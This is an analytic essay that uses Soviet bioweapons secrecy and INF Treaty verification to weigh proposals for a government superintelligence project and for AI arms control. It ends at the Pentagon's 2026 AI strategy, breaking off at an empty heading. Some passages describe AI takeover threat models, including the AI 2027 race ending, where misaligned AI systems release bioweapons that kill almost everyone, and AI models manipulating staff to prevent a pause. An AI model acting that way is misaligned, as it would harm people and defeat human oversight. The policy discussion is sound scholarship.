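On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Researchers later identified 66 deaths. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out the place and date without official records, which the KGB had confiscated. They used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to pay compensation. Of the 66 patients whose movements they could map, including some survivors, 60 had been in a narrow strip that ran four kilometres south from the compound. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Somewhere between a few milligrams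 and nearly a gram of spores escaped.

Meselson and colleagues could not say what caused the release. The usual explanation comes from Alibek, who told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Alibek belonged to the civilian branch of the programme, so he may have heard this secondhand. He also said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city, but that figure seems too high. At a ceramics factory in the strip, 1 to 2 per cent of the daytime workers fell ill. The same rate across all of Sverdlovsk would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

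The army did not tell local health authorities what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, after at least 14 people had died. Medical teams then gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated some 47,000 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, put up posters warning against it and burned uninspected meat at roadblocks. They later reported 64 deaths, which was nearly accurate, but lied about the cause.

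The lie about meat lasted more than a decade. Reports of an epidemic reached Western newspapers in early 1980, and American agencies accused the Soviet military. But when Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, Meselson and several future co-authors thought it was plausible but needed more evidence. From 1990, Russian journalists interviewed doctors in the city who doubted the story. In May 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the epidemic. Pathologists who had performed the autopsies published their evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores, and Meselson's team was able to visit the city.

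If Alibek is right about the filter, competition does not explain the accident, since replacing a filter would have taken almost no time and no rival was close. Secrecy did more to increase the harm, because it deprived doctors of nine days. It also kept neighbours from asking why a plant handling anthrax stood in a large city. The Soviet programme had once shown more caution. In 1937, according to Zilinskas, the deputy director of a military institute near Moscow caught plague in his laboratory, travelled to the capital and infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. The leaders perhaps acted faster because the danger had reached their own city.

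### Exposure without an end

The treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspectors, so other governments depended on defectors to learn about violations. In October 1989 the director of one of the main Soviet laboratories fled to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close it. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that it existed, although Politburo records show that he knew about it.

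Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but the officers kept their posts. Russia agreed that September to let British and American visitors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled over the details until the talks collapsed in 1996. The laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Former Biopreparat plants did open up in return for Western money to convert them to civilian work.

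The Soviet biological weapons programme is much stronger evidence of lock-in under security agencies than the Manhattan Project or the missile gap. The officers and officials in charge kept it going after the rival had stopped, after their own government had signed a treaty against it and after a president had promised to close it. How long it continued after 1992 is unknown.

### Why honest states also refuse inspection

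A state that refuses inspection, as Russia did, may have a reason other than guilt. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal how to attack the country that allows it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. An agreement requires inspection that detects enough to deter cheating but reveals so little else that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

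Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and τ the chance that inspectors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded. Let *S* be the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* the gain from arming successfully compared with being punished, and *k* the cost of the attempt. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, cheating does not pay when

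[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the cheat expects to lose, either because inspectors find the programme or because it succeeds and becomes obvious. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost. For example, if *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and λ is 20 per cent, inspectors need a detection rate of at least 38 per cent. If a faster programme raises λ to 30 per cent, they need at least 71 per cent.

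Suppose that any inspection with a detection rate above 50 per cent would also show the inspecting state where to strike. An agreement is still possible for the slower programme, with a detection rate between 38 and 50 per cent, but not for the faster one. If inspection revealed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting the weapon.

Iraq under Saddam Hussein is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

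Some agreements don't need inspectors. Between the world wars the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to making bombers.

Biological weapons are more like aircraft than battleships, because a plant that makes weapons can resemble one that makes vaccines, and satellite images cannot show what is growing inside. The model therefore predicts that an agreement will not work without inspection, and the Soviet Union's behaviour supports this prediction. The United States lost little by signing, since it had already given up its biological weapons.

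The trade-off is a less convincing explanation of why the Soviets avoided inspection in the first place. They were about to expand a banned programme, and inspectors might have exposed the cheating itself. The United States offers better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, because in the 1990s it also passed up the chance of routine inspections under the convention, mainly to protect the secrets of its defensive research.

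### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty tests the argument on a weapon that was easier to count. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by offering talks while preparing to station 572 American missiles in Europe. The Soviets walked out of the talks in late 1983, when the first American missiles were due, and the talks did not resume until March 1985.

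Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but mobile ones could move at night, so an agreement would need inspectors on the ground. The United States first demanded access to almost any missile-related site at any time. Coe and Vaynman recount that American officials realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA even recommended no inspections. From 1986 the Americans looked for a narrower scheme that would give inspectors access to a single production plant.

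The larger change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985. Soviet governments had long treated inspection as spying. Gorbachev's circle concluded that the military opposed it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about troops in Europe, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see the poor state of Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him. By 1987 the Soviets were proposing inspections more intrusive than those in the final treaty (National Security Archive, 2019). They also gave up the SS-23, or Oka, which was among the Soviet military's most advanced systems, according to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*.

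The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. An official history of the inspections, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, records more than 400 American inspections and more than 230 Soviet ones in the first three years.

Inspectors counted the declared missiles, using tape measures, scales and cameras, and then watched crews blow them up or burn out their motors. Each side could also make 20 inspections a year at short notice, and both used all 60 in those three years.

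Some inspectors lived beside the factories they monitored, the Soviets at Magna, in Utah, and the Americans at Votkinsk, in the Urals. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reports that the Americans used 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner to measure passing vehicles, while the Soviets used a long striped pole.

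The Americans also needed to tell the two missiles apart without learning how the permitted one worked. They built an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage, where the two types differed. In March 1990 the two sides argued about whether the machine was ready, and The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes a missile's departure during the dispute as a rare low point. By the end of the month, the two sides had agreed on procedures and the scanner was working.

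### How the missile treaty ended

The inspections were due to last 13 years and stopped on 1 June 2001, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to an American statement reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), the Russian programme began by the mid-2000s.

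The permanent inspectors might not have prevented Russia from cheating had they stayed, because they had watched only one Russian plant and Russia might have built the new missile elsewhere. The United States detected the violation without them but had no way to make Russia stop. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In this case, more than four years passed between the accusation and the American ultimatum of December 2018.

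By then both governments had reasons to let the treaty end. President Trump also objected that it did not bind China (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The US Department of Defense had begun research on new missiles in 2017, within the treaty's limits. Russia denied the violation and blamed American propaganda (The Pioneer, *Russian Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the United States*, 2019). Neither side made a serious effort to save the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

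### How far the trade-off explains the difference

Coe and Vaynman treat the INF Treaty as a success for their theory because the two sides reached agreement once both thought inspection was safe enough. The case is less clear-cut, because narrower inspections and a new Soviet leadership arrived at about the same time, and Gorbachev's wish for an agreement may have made the risks look smaller. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) examines why adversaries negotiate at all, and argues that how to enforce an agreement is not the first question to ask.

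Gorbachev's wish for agreement cannot be the whole explanation either, because he was denying that the biological programme existed while American inspectors were living at Votkinsk. One difference is that the Americans had missiles in Europe to trade, including some that the Soviets feared could reach Moscow, but no biological weapons. Another is that the SS-20 had been legal until the treaty, so Gorbachev could give it up without confessing to anything, whereas admitting to the biological programme meant admitting to years of lies. He was also politically weak by 1990, and Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo.

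The missile treaty refutes the strongest form of scepticism about arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, but the Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s while the United States, its main enemy, watched. A sceptic could reply that Gorbachev no longer considered the missiles critical, and that Russia returned to missiles of this kind when its leaders changed their minds.

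### Conditions for an agreement on AI

The two treaties suggest that an agreement can end a race if the weapons are easy to count, the inspections are tolerable and the leaders want to end it. Large data centres would meet the first condition fairly well, since they are hard to hide from satellites. AI software would not, because anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file, and deleting one copy in front of inspectors would prove nothing about the others. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for a similar reason. Negotiators might therefore have to limit only the hardware. The first American–Soviet agreement on long-range missiles did something like this in 1972, limiting launchers because satellites could see silos but could not count the missiles.

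Tolerable inspection would be harder to arrange, even for data centres. The same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a banned model, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. Checking this could expose trade secrets, customers' data and military work in the same building. Inspectors would need an equivalent of CargoScan that could tell forbidden work from permitted work while revealing little else, and proposals for verifying AI agreements have to solve this problem. Inspectors would also need to work fast. If a few months of hidden training could give one side a decisive advantage, λ and *G* would both be high, and even a small chance of missing the training might be too much.

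No inspection scheme can make leaders want to stop. Gorbachev was willing to overrule his generals on missiles, and he could gain something from the United States in return. A government that believed it was about to win a race to superintelligence would have less reason to bargain, and one that had hidden a project in breach of an earlier promise would first have to admit it.

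## Proposals and scenarios for a government superintelligence project

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, warned national security officials in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that armed forces competing for better technology would sometimes lose control of what they built. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the paper. Danzig understood why officials wanted technological superiority but did not think it was the same as security. Superior weapons may deter attacks, but they do not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads soon after it is invented, often to states that spend less on safety, and a pathogen or AI system that one of them released by mistake could harm Americans too.

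Danzig saw no reliable way to estimate these risks or stop them from growing. He also expected little from keeping "humans in the loop" to oversee automated systems. He advised preparing for accidents, designing systems that recover well from failure, and helping adversaries control their own technology, for example by agreeing on how to report accidents. Many later supporters of a government AI project reversed his argument, claiming that superiority would leave room for safety measures.

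### From a forecast to a recommendation

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government superintelligence project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to act slowly until something frightened them, such as a model that could help novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs. The leading developers would then merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the government would not have to own them.

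Aschenbrenner presented a government project mainly as a prediction, but he also thought it the only sane option. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He doubted that any private company could protect it from Chinese spies. He also did not want a chief executive to control it, because that person might be able to overthrow the US government. He argued that competing companies would be tempted to rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety.

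Aschenbrenner's own example suggests how hard it would be to use the lead to make time for safety work. The project's safety measurements become ambiguous, and delaying the next training run (the computation that produces a new model) by three months would give researchers time to investigate. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner does not say what the project should do. He is confident that start-ups would handle such a choice worse than a government, but not that a government would handle it well.

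Kannegieter (2024), writing for Lawfare, questioned the assumptions behind the forecast that AGI might arrive as soon as 2027. The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which step in building AGI the United States could stop China from copying. Its author doubts that it would be the software that organises a model's work, because a few engineers at the author's start-up built an effective version in a few months. If every important step were that easy to copy, a secret project would gain little time.

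In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman observed that this view was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues quoted President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but found his government's actions less consistent than his slogans.

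### The vote in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, follows a race to superintelligence month by month. It is intended as a forecast, not a recommendation. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to speed up its own research, and a small committee gains power over the project. Signs then appear that OpenBrain's most advanced model is misaligned, and the committee must decide whether to press on or to slow down and reassess the risks. The argument for pressing on is that China is "just a few months behind".

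In the "race" ending, the committee continues the race. The AI systems build a robot economy that no longer needs people, and in 2030 they release biological weapons that kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee slows down because of public pressure and worries about alignment.

Both endings start from the same lead of a few months, so the length of the lead does not determine the outcome. In one ending the committee slows down, while in the other it thinks the lead is too short to risk doing so. Safety measures are therefore possible in the race ending, but the committee refuses them. A story cannot show how a real committee would vote, but this one identifies what to look for in real cases: who has a vote, what they know about the model and how far ahead they believe they are.

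The same group has since proposed a way to avoid such a vote. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 six writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under their proposal, developers would do research more slowly and disclose more about it. The proposal would also spread power over more companies and countries, whereas a centralised project would concentrate it.

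### How central control could help safety

A centralised project would remove competition between American companies. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario, describes a race in which one American company is about a month ahead of two others and more than six months ahead of the leading Chinese company. None of the three American companies will slow down, for fear of losing to the others. If they merged, the front-runner's lead over its nearest rival would grow from one month to six. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the front-runner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, that would allow more caution unless the Americans feared China at least six times as much as they feared one another. But in this scenario the Chinese government also steals the front-runner's AI model, which could erase much of the lead.

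Real companies already felt this pressure in 2025, according to the policy researcher Miles Brundage in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Brundage attributes part of the change to better testing procedures and part to competition.

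Security is another argument for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model without government help. Such a theft would eliminate the lead and any chance to use it for safety work. But a government project might leak too, as the wartime Manhattan Project did. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security could put off talented researchers, and that concentrating the project in a few places would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

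Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts, to make a centralised project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea.

| Safety feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities, an emergency channel to the president and protection for staff who dissent |
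| Pause protocols | Risk limits that halt development, and power for both staff and leaders to stop a training run |
| Board oversight | A board of technical experts with legal power to block important decisions |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists who track rivals and plan for crises such as theft or a military threat |
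| Verification project | Research on how to check compliance with international agreements |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems that do research, and plans to use them for safety work |

The pause protocols are the most detailed. A junior researcher who saw an extreme and imminent danger could ask one designated colleague to stop a training run at once. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher might have to justify the pause within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board, which would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could misuse this power. Staff could instead request a pause and reviewers could decide quickly, but that may be too slow if control can be lost within minutes.

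The board would also vote before a training run, after its first phase, before the project used the model internally and before the model gained access to new systems. At each point the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system was safe enough. Going ahead would require more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a watertight safety case for very advanced models, so she thinks pauses are likely. She wants the project's leaders to be ready to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly.

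In her view, one advantage of a single project is that it could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. That holds for American companies, but a Chinese project could still overtake it. She accepts that fear of foreign adversaries could tempt those running the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. The board would therefore most likely face pressure when its veto mattered most. Sandia's vote on American warheads suggests that such a veto can work inside a secret programme, although the cases in which it worked did not threaten the whole arms race.

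A government project would also concentrate power. Aschenbrenner replies that American courts, elections and military traditions have restrained the government for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed their first test. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's main officials. Katzke and Futerman are less confident, because the few people in control of a superintelligence would have an advantage over everyone else in the country, including the institutions meant to restrain them. A superintelligence would need to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier can. A secret race allows little of the time and public debate needed to work out how to ensure this.

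### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make their case against a race by accepting two of its supporters' beliefs for the sake of argument and asking what follows.

The case for the United States racing to build superintelligence depends on two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. If it would not, a state could safely come second. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Otherwise, the rival would have no reason to race the United States.

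If both beliefs are true and the United States starts a project, China would see that the project's success could leave it defenceless. China might then decide that a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than waiting. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the states that were behind regularly went to war.

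They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might fail to notice the importance of superintelligence, but that contradicts the second belief. The United States might hide its progress, but its data centres would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it could win the race, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that supporters want to use to work on safety. China could also shrink that lead by stealing the project's results, and preventing the theft would make an attack more attractive.

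If the same beliefs are correct, losing control of AI is also more dangerous and more likely. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers. To outpace all its rivals, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, perhaps by automating AI research. Methods of control that worked on one version might then fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the chance of losing control, but they argue that it is higher if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. The third danger is the concentration of power, which could destroy American democracy even if the United States won the race.

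They conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, read in the way their argument requires, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 2, and the rival gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival will show restraint, restraint has an expected value of 10*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

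The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reject this because they expect a lone winner to face war, loss of control or the collapse of its own political system. Their argument therefore holds only if these risks are large in total, though they leave open how large the risk of losing control is. Aschenbrenner could accept every danger they describe and still want to race if he thought a long lead would reduce those dangers enough.

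Rendall and colleagues reply in an October 2026 paper that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. The country must then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it without intolerable harm. It must also care enough about safety to use its lead to make AI safer. The three researchers see little sign of that commitment in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern about alignment.

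They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country seems likely to start a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. An attack becomes more likely if one side can see that the other's AI systems have begun to improve themselves rapidly. A race could also turn a crisis in Taiwan into a war, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there. These doubts weaken the warning about war but do not support racing, since leaders who thought superintelligence was fiction would have no reason to race for it.

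Rendall and colleagues also suggest that a government could share what it learns about alignment with rival states without a treaty, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons. A classified AI project could do the same, but its security officers would have to decide which safety research revealed nothing useful about building more capable systems.

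### Can anyone recognise a superintelligence project?

An agreement not to build superintelligence would require each side to recognise a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman think this would be possible, relying on a framework that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published in 2023. The framework classifies technologies by how easily inspectors can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how deeply they are embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they will discover more secrets along the way when the technology is more deeply embedded.

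Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but they think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need the largest data centres, full of specialised chips, and because nothing in the economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. States could make inspection less intrusive by keeping the project's computers away from those that run military AI.

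Vaynman and Volpe themselves are more pessimistic in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost identical and inspections would reveal too much. Inspectors could enter a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's army, but to check an advanced AI model they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it.

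The two views are compatible if superintelligence comes from a separate project with its own buildings. They conflict if a company develops it by improving the models it already sells, because the forbidden work would then share chips and buildings with the company's ordinary business. Although nobody depends on superintelligence yet, a great deal of business relies on the companies, staff and data centres that would produce it. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement to cover all projects at the frontier of general-purpose AI, which would include the industry's most valuable products.

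Their premise could also become less true over time. They note that control would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement based on counting large data centres might therefore work for some years and then fail.

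Governments can sometimes make military uses of a technology easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s, both countries had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI similarly recognisable, for example with distinct hardware. This could help inspectors identify AI weapons, but a superintelligence might be dangerous before anyone put it into a weapon. The missile example is more relevant to a centralised project, because a rival could recognise work at a separate government site more easily than the same work inside a company, though the site would also be easier to attack.

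### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to prevent a bid for dominance in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They do not expect companies to pause voluntarily or governments to stay out of AI. They want each state to know that if it came close to dominating the others, its rivals would sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Alongside deterrence, states would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and compete by strengthening their economies and armed forces.

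The three authors also fear that leaders would gamble on safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and imagine officials accepting a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Leaders would have less to gain from such a gamble if sabotage made victory impossible.

The first difficulty is whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can still retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before a superintelligence exists. Nobody has agreed on what would count as a bid for dominance, and a state that attacked too early might start a war over an ordinary commercial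 model, while one that waited too long might no longer be able to respond.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller discusses how to prevent attacks on AI projects. A defending state can protect its data centres, threaten to retaliate or reassure its rival, but some of these measures work against each other. Burying its computers and surrounding them with guards makes them harder for a rival to sabotage, which weakens the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors want. But leaving them exposed as a sign of good faith also makes them vulnerable to cheaper and smaller attacks.

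Threats of retaliation may not protect a front-runner. Mueller compares a state losing the race to a chess player who would give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. Such a state might accept damage to its own AI project in return for damage to a better one. It might also hope that nobody could prove it was responsible for a cyberattack. On the other hand, China's leaders may not want to attack American projects. They could let the Americans do the expensive early work, learn from it through espionage and try to make better use of the results.

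Even successful deterrence might not make AI safe. It would prevent any rival from getting far ahead, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a close race is the most dangerous kind. Deterrence could offset this by removing the reward for suddenly pushing ahead. But two states could still approach superintelligence side by side, each taking risks that never seemed large enough to justify an attack.

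### Speed as a source of stability

Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, defends faster development in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states do not know their rivals' progress or intentions. Similar uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. If development were quick and visible, governments could form accurate expectations of one another sooner. AGI might then help them avoid mistakes, for example by showing how a blockade or sanctions could escalate.

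Kreps's argument depends on moderate openness. Companies could keep their algorithms secret, but rival governments would need to see test results and roughly how much computing power each project used. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not. She hopes that states will gradually disclose more, since all of them want to avoid a catastrophic misunderstanding.

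Brundage objects that speed is itself the danger, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and security. The two also disagree about timing. In 2025 Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty that worries Kreps, but would also leave governments less time to agree on what to disclose.

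The missile gap supports Kreps's view that uncertainty can drive an arms build-up. It is weaker evidence that clarity eases tensions, since the Soviets tested their largest bomb soon after Washington revealed that the United States was ahead. Her argument also gives little support to a secret government project, because classification would hide the test results and computing figures on which her case for speed depends.

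### What each proposal assumes

Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman, *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Kreps disagree about policy partly because they make different assumptions. The table lists what would have to be true for each approach to work.

| Approach | Lead | Secrecy | Leaders' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government project (Aschenbrenner) | Long enough to spend part of it on safety | Keeps models from foreign spies | Americans value safety enough to delay; rivals decide not to attack |
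| Joint restraint (Katzke and Futerman) | Too risky to pursue, even for the likely winner | Cannot hide a large project | Both sides think restraint is better than winning alone |
| Threat of sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Short enough for rivals to act in time | Cannot hide a bid for dominance | Each side believes the threat and knows what would trigger it |
| Fast, open development (Kreps) | Visible to all sides | Covers algorithms but not overall progress | Leaders become calmer when they know more |

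Only the government project needs strong secrecy, and that secrecy must stop spies from stealing the model, not keep China from knowing about the project. A secure project that everyone knows about is easier to achieve than a hidden one, but it produces the situation Katzke and Futerman fear most, in which a rival can see the danger and cannot catch up by stealing.

Countries' beliefs about AI's military power matter in all of these scenarios. Mueller warns that fear of a disarming attack could provoke a war even if no AI system could carry out such an attack. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power when its rival is nervous. This advice is hard to follow for companies seeking investment and officials seeking a budget, because they have an incentive to exaggerate.

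The hardest assumption for a government project to meet may be that its leaders would know how far ahead they were. If their best estimate of the lead is six months, give or take three, they can count on only three months, and a three-month safety delay would use up all of it. A director as cautious as General Groves, who would not rely on a correct British report about the German bomb programme, would not delay at all.

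## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

A government superintelligence project was still only proposed in early 2026, but the Pentagon had begun to describe AI as a race. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Seven weeks later he moved to cut off Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it refused a contract term the strategy requires.

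The strategy is about using AI rather than building it. The Department buys its most capable models from companies, and Hegseth mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. He wants to give troops and staff existing models faster than an enemy can equip its own forces with them.

### A race to field models

Hegseth tells the Department that "speed wins" and sets deadlines to match.

| Order | Deadline |
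|---|---|
| Field the newest AI models | Within 30 days of public release |
| Show seven "pace-setting projects" to their first users | Within six months |
| Justify any refusal of the AI office's data requests | Within seven days |
| Put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts | Within 180 days |

A mistake would do far more harm in some of the seven projects than in others. One gives AI models to the Department's three million staff, many of whom will use them for office work. Another develops AI agents for battle management, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wants all seven to iterate quickly and learn from failure, which is sensible for paperwork but riskier for strikes. He also requires the Department's AI office to rank a wider group of projects each month by speed and impact, but sets no comparable measure for safety.

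The 30-day target is a criterion for choosing suppliers, and it limits the time for testing. Before the Department approves a new Claude model for operational use, for example, cloud companies test its security and the Department evaluates its behaviour. Unless developers hand over their models before release, these checks have to fit into 30 days.

Hegseth also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. He wants officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever delays the tests. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts some testing rules among the obstacles. The board could use its power to waive requirements that delay tests or to waive the testing rules themselves.

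Hegseth gives little evidence that the race is close. He writes that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI, but he doesn't name them or estimate how fast they are moving. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a front-runner uses its lead to take more safety precautions, whereas Hegseth wants to extend the lead. He also expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future", and in the model of Han and colleagues a long race usually favours safe play.

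### What "imperfect alignment" means

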